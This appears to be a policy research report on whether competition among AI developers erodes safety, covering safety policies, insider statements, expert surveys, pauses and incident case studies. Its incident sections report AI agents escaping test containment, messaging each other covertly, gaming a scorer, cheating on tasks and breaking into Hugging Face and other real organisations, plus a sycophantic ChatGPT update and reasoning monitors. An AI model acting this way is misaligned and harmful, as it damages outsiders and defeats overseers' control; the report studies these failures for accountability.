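The clause is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw circumstances in which a rival's carelessness would lead OpenAI to lower its own requirements, but not that this has happened. With Astra, OpenAI used the framework to justify stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework, so the clause may be changed or removed.

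### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company has measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under this commitment, Anthropic would pause if it could not provide adequate protection in time. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

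In the current version of its policy, 3.4, Anthropic separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Of the second set it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it attributes this to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on many developers, so if a careful one paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason in a Time interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. He said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

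This is close to a developer saying outright that it is in the position the race models describe, but a developer with purely commercial motives might make the same argument so that it could keep selling its products. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected rivals to be careless, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind them.

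In Gan's model, a developer that pauses alone still reduces its own part of the danger, so a lone pause is not useless. Anthropic goes further than calling a lone pause useless and says it could leave the world less safe than before. Whether that is true depends on how much Anthropic's safety research and its influence on other companies are worth, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of either.

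The policy still contains promises that depend on competitors. The first two promises in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. The last row shows the case that the promises don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
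| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

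The first row resembles the leader's position in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead. The second row fits a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so if the policy is sincere, Anthropic most needs assurance about its rivals.

That assurance would be hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has four such competitors, all of them careful, and an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it would have strong evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time. Otherwise, the promise would not apply, even though all four were careful.

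Another part of the policy could eventually provide better evidence of a race than any of these promises. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. If it finds that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, it has to explain how its rivals compare and how the comparison affected its decision. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. Such a report would record, at the time of the decision, that a developer accepted danger because of its competitors.

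Anthropic has been more cautious since February than its written policy requires. In November 2026 it delayed its next large training run. It also delayed the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But once a company has withdrawn a promise, its rivals can no longer count on it to do what it had promised, even if it still does.

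### Late and missing safety documents

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a major release, describing how they tested the model and what they found. Several cards have come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and did not need one.

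A developer can test a model on time and still publish the documentation late. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and had treated that release as experimental. Such delays are likely in a race, because writing up results takes time that a hurried company may prefer to spend elsewhere, but they are also likely when a team is understaffed or a company dislikes scrutiny. They mainly affect people outside the company. For the first three weeks, people using Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card from which to judge whether Google had tested it enough.

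Internal deployment leaves even less of a public record. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses certain kinds of risk significantly greater than those it has already covered, its policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis. The company can use the model internally throughout that time.

### How the written policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

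| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who can decide | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for unidentified risks. This matters for the dispute over testing times because automated tests are weakest against these risks. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry, as in the example of the two developers who misjudge each other.

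Low scores are weak evidence of a race, because the field is young and the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do, and the scoring involved judgement. The law may also encourage vagueness. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, so a company has reason to promise less than it intends to do.

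In governance, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Other industries worked out such arrangements long ago, so a lack of technical knowledge cannot explain these scores, and hiring an auditor does not take months of testing. A racing company might avoid hiring one because someone independent enough to question a release could also delay it. But companies with no close rival sometimes dislike oversight too, and the review provides no way to distinguish the two motives.

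### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. At that pace, a developer that tested a new model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could expect the lead to change three or four times before release. A model that would have led the field when testing began might be well behind by the end.

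The count shows that competition is close, which every explanation of the race requires, but it doesn't show that anyone cut a test short. It also leaves out any stronger models that companies may be using internally. And the short leads can support the opposite argument, that developers have less reason to rush, because a seven-week lead is worth less than one that lasts for years. A developer that gives up the lead for a month of testing may soon have another chance at it, unless customers and investors stay with whoever was first.

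Such close competition also makes it harder to measure whether developers test for less time when a rival is near. Researchers need some periods when no rival is near to compare against, and there have been few since early 2024. GPT-4 is a useful comparison partly because it was released before then.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it is clearly ahead faces a similar difficulty. The promise takes effect only if no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The same policy gives outside reviewers of a Risk Report 30 days to comment, which alone would use up more than half of a typical seven-week lead.

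## What insiders and experts say about competitive pressure

A developer that would wait if its rivals did can look the same as one that would never wait. Its staff may know which kind it is, and in the second half of 2026 many employees of AI developers spoke publicly about the pace of AI development.

### Leaders who want everyone to slow down

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes his company's interest from the common interest. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, because it considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier". He adds that he is not calling a great acceleration "the right collective action" for researchers. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at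 full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

This is direct evidence that competition shapes what OpenAI works on, but the essay does not say that OpenAI released a system early or cut a test short. Pachocki would still have a reason to hurry if every careful rival stopped, because of the need to build defences against other people's dangerous AI. He also says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, which it would not do if racing were always its best choice.

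OpenAI published the essay alongside a post about its progress in automating research. The post reported a record number of experiments per researcher in August, according to Fortune (2026). A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) (roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes must not scare us"), objects that Pachocki wants OpenAI to be fastest and everybody to slow down, and that only the first can happen. The commentary treats this as a contradiction, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also race while asking for a limit on everyone.

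Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar appeal within a week. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute, and he proposes three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires other companies in democratic countries and some help from governments. The third requires agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic thus committed itself at once to the step that costs it little speed, and left limits on speed to be agreed with others. (It later delayed a training run on its own.)

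Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. If he means it, he does not fit well with Barnett's explanation that developers race because they think the danger is small or the benefits of speed are worth it. But competition does not explain all his past decisions either. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

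The broadest appeal came from employees, who published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when Willison blogged about it. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories, along with Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

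The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). It doesn't ask for a slowdown now, and no signatory promised one. Someone who thought the present pace was safe could sign it in case a slowdown became necessary later. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff at competing companies want restraint to be possible, but much weaker evidence that their employers would choose it.

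### Coxon's two explanations

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had trained models after working at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his charge that "neither company is acting responsibly". In a passage quoted by Calcalist, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

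Only the second explanation involves a race, since the first is a misjudgement of risk. Anthropic's position, as Coxon describes it, resembles Tan's example, in which fear of disaster makes developers hurry because each trusts its own system more than its rival's.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means making safety something companies compete on, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He also admits that this method works best when Anthropic leads, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

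CA23 (2026) agrees with Coxon in a forum essay, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which is too short for much research, but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Because that concession comes from a critic, it supports Amodei's account of competition over safety better than his own stories about recruits do.

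In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation is therefore not evidence that competition had already shortened Anthropic's tests. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of the haste comes from misreading rivals, and more reliable information about them could reduce it.

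According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon suggested agreements between laboratories to control their pace, or a temporary industry-wide ban on certain advances.

### What the statements cost

A company that doesn't intend to wait can still say that it would wait if others did. Suppose half of all developers really would. If 90 percent of those say so, and 80 percent of the others also say so because it is good publicity, then a developer who says it has a 53 percent chance of being sincere, only slightly above the original 50 percent. If insincere developers had enough to lose by saying it that only 10 percent of them did, the chance would be 90 percent.

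Signing a letter that more than a thousand colleagues and several bosses have signed takes very little sacrifice. Coxon gave up more. According to Mills, he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which could lose value from his criticism of that company or gain value from the harm he did to its main rival. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says about the danger, but not that he is right about his managers' motives, which he had only a short time to observe.

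Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that sceptics see such warnings as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Promotion could explain the 10 percent estimate, but it does not explain well why Hubinger would tell future investors that there is no plan. Pachocki similarly admitted that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models, reading their written reasoning, is becoming less dependable.

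Both admissions are about danger. Neither man said that his company would have tested a particular system for longer if its rivals had done the same, which is what an investigator would need to know. Amodei comes closer in his second essay, where he claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That would be a sacrifice, and outsiders could give the claim more weight if they could check the amounts.

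### Those who disagree

Some executives doubt the premise of the race. Amjad Masad runs Replit, a company that uses Anthropic's models to help businesses write software. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson reports his view that bottlenecks will hold AI back for years and that a sudden "intelligence explosion" is less real than Anthropic thinks. If so, the first developer to automate AI research would gain less, and the race would be less intense. Ordinary releases would still carry risks, and Olson argues that the immediate dangers of cyberattack deserve more attention than extinction.

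Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but expects research to continue at its present speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's suggestion that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would protect the public from some of the dangers of release, but it would not restrict internal deployment, and the Hugging Face break-in began during internal testing.

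Other critics accept that the race is harmful but distrust the people who want to slow it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. His argument is about who should make the rule, so a reader can accept it and still think developers need one.

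The Chinese criticism goes further. The commentary on Huxiu argues that audits and mandatory standards turn the industry leaders' position into law, and that a slowdown means followers never catch up. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

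A company can benefit from a rule and still have good reasons for supporting it. Sincere developers in a tragedy of the commons would benefit from the limit they asked for, as the five developers in the opening example would. The important question is whether their rivals would benefit too, which depends on how the rule works.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower that moves at the same speed. If a rule stopped all work beyond the leader's present level, the follower would catch up in six months. If the rule instead halved everyone's speed, the follower would need a year to reach that level, so the lead would grow from six months to a year. Fixed costs can also favour large companies. An audit that cost $50 million a year would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earned $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earned $100 million.

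In a June statement quoted by Olson, Anthropic warned against a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up". In his September essay, Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage or America's lead. He also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese critics are therefore right that the plan aims to keep their companies behind. Amodei defends that aim as a protection against authoritarian governments, but it gives Chinese developers less reason to join than an equal limit would.

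The evidence on domestic rivals is mixed. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an earlier letter supporting open AI development. The company also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found a draft bill leaked from the company stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on, but it would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. A company that wanted to be both safe and ahead might do all of these things, whereas one that wanted only to shield itself from competitors would have little reason to invite outside evaluators in first.

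### What 272 experts think

Surveys can show whether people outside the leading companies share the worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), but each rated only the risks within their expertise. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

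Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The table shows the four highest-rated risks, first if companies and governments carry on as they are and then if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
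| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts estimated that mitigation would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 58 percent, compared with about 40 to 45 percent for the other three risks. The study warns that risks with a higher starting probability have more room to fall, but competition started lowest of the four. The experts therefore seem to think mitigation would work unusually well against it. However, the study did not specify the mitigations, so some experts may have imagined a common rule and others only better voluntary practice.

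The experts agreed less about priorities. When all of them picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, and competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, 12.0 to 21.6 percent, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts could be much further apart, and the average could be wrong. They agreed more about who should act, assigning most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators.

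The survey is weak evidence about causes because its definition of competitive dynamics already assumes that racing makes releases less safe, and the experts rated how much harm would result. Experts who doubted that link could give a low rating, so the high average shows that many accept it. But they may have accepted it because of the same models and news reports that other people rely on. Many of the study's authors also took part as experts, and one author, The Anh Han, helped develop two of the race models and experiments described earlier, so the panel's judgement is not fully independent of that work. The experts also could not have seen how long a developer would have tested the same system without rivals.

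## Incidents in which AI systems harmed outsiders

Incident reports can record what surveys miss, such as what a developer knew before something went wrong and who bore the harm afterwards. The evidence for the best-documented recent cases comes mainly from the developers' own accounts. These accounts are most believable where the developers admit mistakes, but they contain little about deadlines or rivals.

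### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

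ChatGPT's users bore the risk of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in a million of them to do something dangerous, that would have been about 500 people. OpenAI's explanation gives no estimate of the actual harm.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval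 than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy.

OpenAI could therefore have found the fault, and some testers had partly found it. More time spent on the same tests would not have helped, because users would have kept approving. OpenAI needed to test for flattery or trust its testers more.

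The OpenAI case fits overconfidence in a measurement better than a race. OpenAI's explanation does not mention rivals, and a monopolist that judged its product by thumbs-up ratings could have made the same mistake. A company competing for users could easily have made the fault worse, though, because the customers in OpenAI's trial liked it.

The incident also gives some support to OpenAI's argument for learning by deployment. Real use revealed within three days what the tests had missed, and OpenAI withdrew the update. But the company had released it to everyone within two days, too quickly for early users' experience to protect the rest. OpenAI said afterwards that it might let volunteers try some models first.

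### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and tried to keep the models off the internet. The agents (copies of the models that can carry out long tasks on their own) got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

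Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they should have had no contact with one another. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

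Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject those answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

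Hugging Face had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the attacker, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists, told law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and used an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies.

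Other developers' precautions made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's and blocked them. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines.

OpenAI was also harmed. Its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and it later paused some training. These reports give no figure for either company's losses, so readers cannot work out what share of the total losses fell on outsiders.

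### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the test, but those on call advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service |
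| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it |

Some of the software weaknesses the agents exploited were previously unknown, so OpenAI could not have repaired them in advance. But some OpenAI staff had known for more than six weeks that agents were communicating and getting online without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

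After the break-in, OpenAI also reviewed the training records and found that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings for shortcuts during training. Some of these shortcuts had earned it rewards, which unintentionally made it more likely to try them again.

OpenAI already had a system monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

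The best evidence of haste is that OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. A company under pressure to finish might do that, but so might one that believed its repairs had worked. Monitoring also uses computing power, so a company in a race would have a reason to do less of it. But OpenAI was already monitoring most of its coding agents, and it may have left these tests unmonitored because it thought they were safely sealed off.

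Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside the scope of their inquiry. They took no payment for the inquiry but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes this.

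### One contractor and three developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April. All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers. In August, Meta disclosed an intrusion from one of Irregular's tests. In September, Google confirmed three that had taken place in May.

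| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped on finding that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Took credentials from one organisation and reached several hundred rows of live data | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's systems | No; its reasoning wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
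| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Entered one company's systems | Not disclosed |
| Gemini (Google) | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or publicly exposed credentials | Yes, according to Google |

In each case, the test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. Anthropic, which had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular told NPR (2026) that the Meta case was the same kind of incident as Anthropic's. A spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) said the firm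 had since fixed all the problems it knew of.

The affected outsiders were often unaware of the incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. In Meta's case, one of Mann's sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta gave NPR no further details.

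Anthropic found all three of its cases within two days of starting to look. It already knew what to look for, but it admits that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have revealed the problem sooner. Checking whether a supposedly sealed computer can reach the internet takes very little time, so carelessness seems a likelier explanation than a deliberate trade of safety for speed. But overworked staff can forget quick checks as well as slow ones, and a race could be the reason they are overworked.

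In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejects the explanation altogether, writing that misconfigurations "are unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and criticising the testing norms of the whole industry. The developers' reasons make no difference to the organisations that the models entered, but those reasons matter for choosing a remedy, since a federal standard for test environments would help against carelessness even if no company was racing.

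### Did the systems share a fault?

The Irregular cases show that developers can share a fault even if their models have nothing in common. Suppose three developers use separate contractors, and each contractor independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving an internet connection open. The chance that all three developers have the problem is 0.1 percent. If they all use the same contractor, and any mistake it makes affects all three, the chance is 10 percent.

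The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also describes Irregular as central to the Hugging Face break-in. That conflicts with OpenAI's technical report, which says the tests ran in OpenAI's own research environment. Containment also failed in different ways, since OpenAI's agents had to break out of that environment, whereas the models in Irregular's tests had an open connection.

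The models may also share a fault. Models from four developers, given a hacking exercise, all attacked real systems. Similar training could explain this, which would support the assumption in some analyses of release timing that one system's failure is informative about the others. But models that believe they are in an exercise have little reason to stop, and they behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three to stop, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

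OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which helped to uncover the other incidents. Anthropic began its review two days later, and Irregular told Google about the Gemini cases at the end of the month. Google made sure that the three affected companies knew but did not tell the public, because it believed the model had done no damage. The Wall Street Journal first reported the Gemini cases in September.

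Google avoided some criticism by staying silent. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that both companies pause development, The Irish Times reports. Developers that expect such a response may be slower to disclose their next incident, and other companies with the same fault would then take longer to find it.

### Harm before release

All the intrusions took place during tests, not deployment, and they harmed people who had no connection with the tests. A rule that only delayed public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI was never going to release.

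Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities can itself create danger, although race models usually assume that testing makes systems safer and that the danger comes from doing too little of it. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 led to an intrusion. If a rule for all developers doubled the number of such runs without improving containment, the expected number of intrusions would also double. More testing therefore protects outsiders only if developers also secure the test environments.

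The tests do not show how the same models would behave for customers, because developers deliberately remove safeguards for tests like these. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could reduce its models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the exercise more than a hundredfold. The risk from internal use may fall between that in tests and that in commercial products, since a developer's staff can work with a model that lacks some of the protections customers get.

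### What the accounts leave out

None of the companies named competition as a cause in their published explanations. News reports, such as The Star's, often mention both the race and an intrusion without giving evidence that one led to the other. NPR noted that Meta issued its statement on the day it announced a preview of a new coding tool. The timing shows how busy Meta was in August, but the faulty test had already happened.

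The companies' silence about rivals is slight evidence against haste as a cause, because competitive pressure would have been a convenient excuse. But a company facing possible lawsuits has good reason not to admit that it put a deadline ahead of safety.

Independent investigators could look further. METR has called for inquiries into the root causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, which it expects could take weeks or months. The Decoder reports that METR's questions include which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. These questions are mostly about the models, so investigators would also have to ask about the managers to find out whether a race contributed. In the Hugging Face case, they could ask who had the authority to stop the test on 27 June, what those people expected to lose by delaying,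 and whether anyone mentioned a competitor's next release.

### Why incident counts are not a rate

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports 233 AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. This rise does not measure how much more dangerous AI systems became, because it is not adjusted for how much people used them. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the number of incidents per use fell by 22 percent.

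Changes in reporting can have just as large an effect. Suppose that only 20 percent of incidents became public in 2024, but 30 percent did in 2025. The true number would then have risen by about 4 percent, from about 1,165 to about 1,207. If reporting instead became less complete, the true increase would be larger than 55 percent. Incidents can also stay out of public counts for months. In the Google cases, the first news reports came four months after the intrusions.

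It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports and summarises them with AI. Two of its entries from 6 August 2026 appear to describe the same intrusion by Meta's model. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered another company's internal systems and harmed property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. Another entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers three intrusions. Counting entries would therefore give two incidents for Meta, whose model entered one company, and one for Anthropic, whose models entered three organisations.

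## Pauses, pledges and binding rules

After the July intrusions, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work while their rivals carried on. If going ahead were always the dominant strategy, neither company would have stopped alone. The pauses are a test of the theory, but the result depends on why the companies stopped and what they lost by stopping.

### Who stopped, and for how long

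| Developer and date in 2026 | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking skill |
| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks | To tighten its rules |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
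| OpenAI, late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | More time to meet its safety criteria |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

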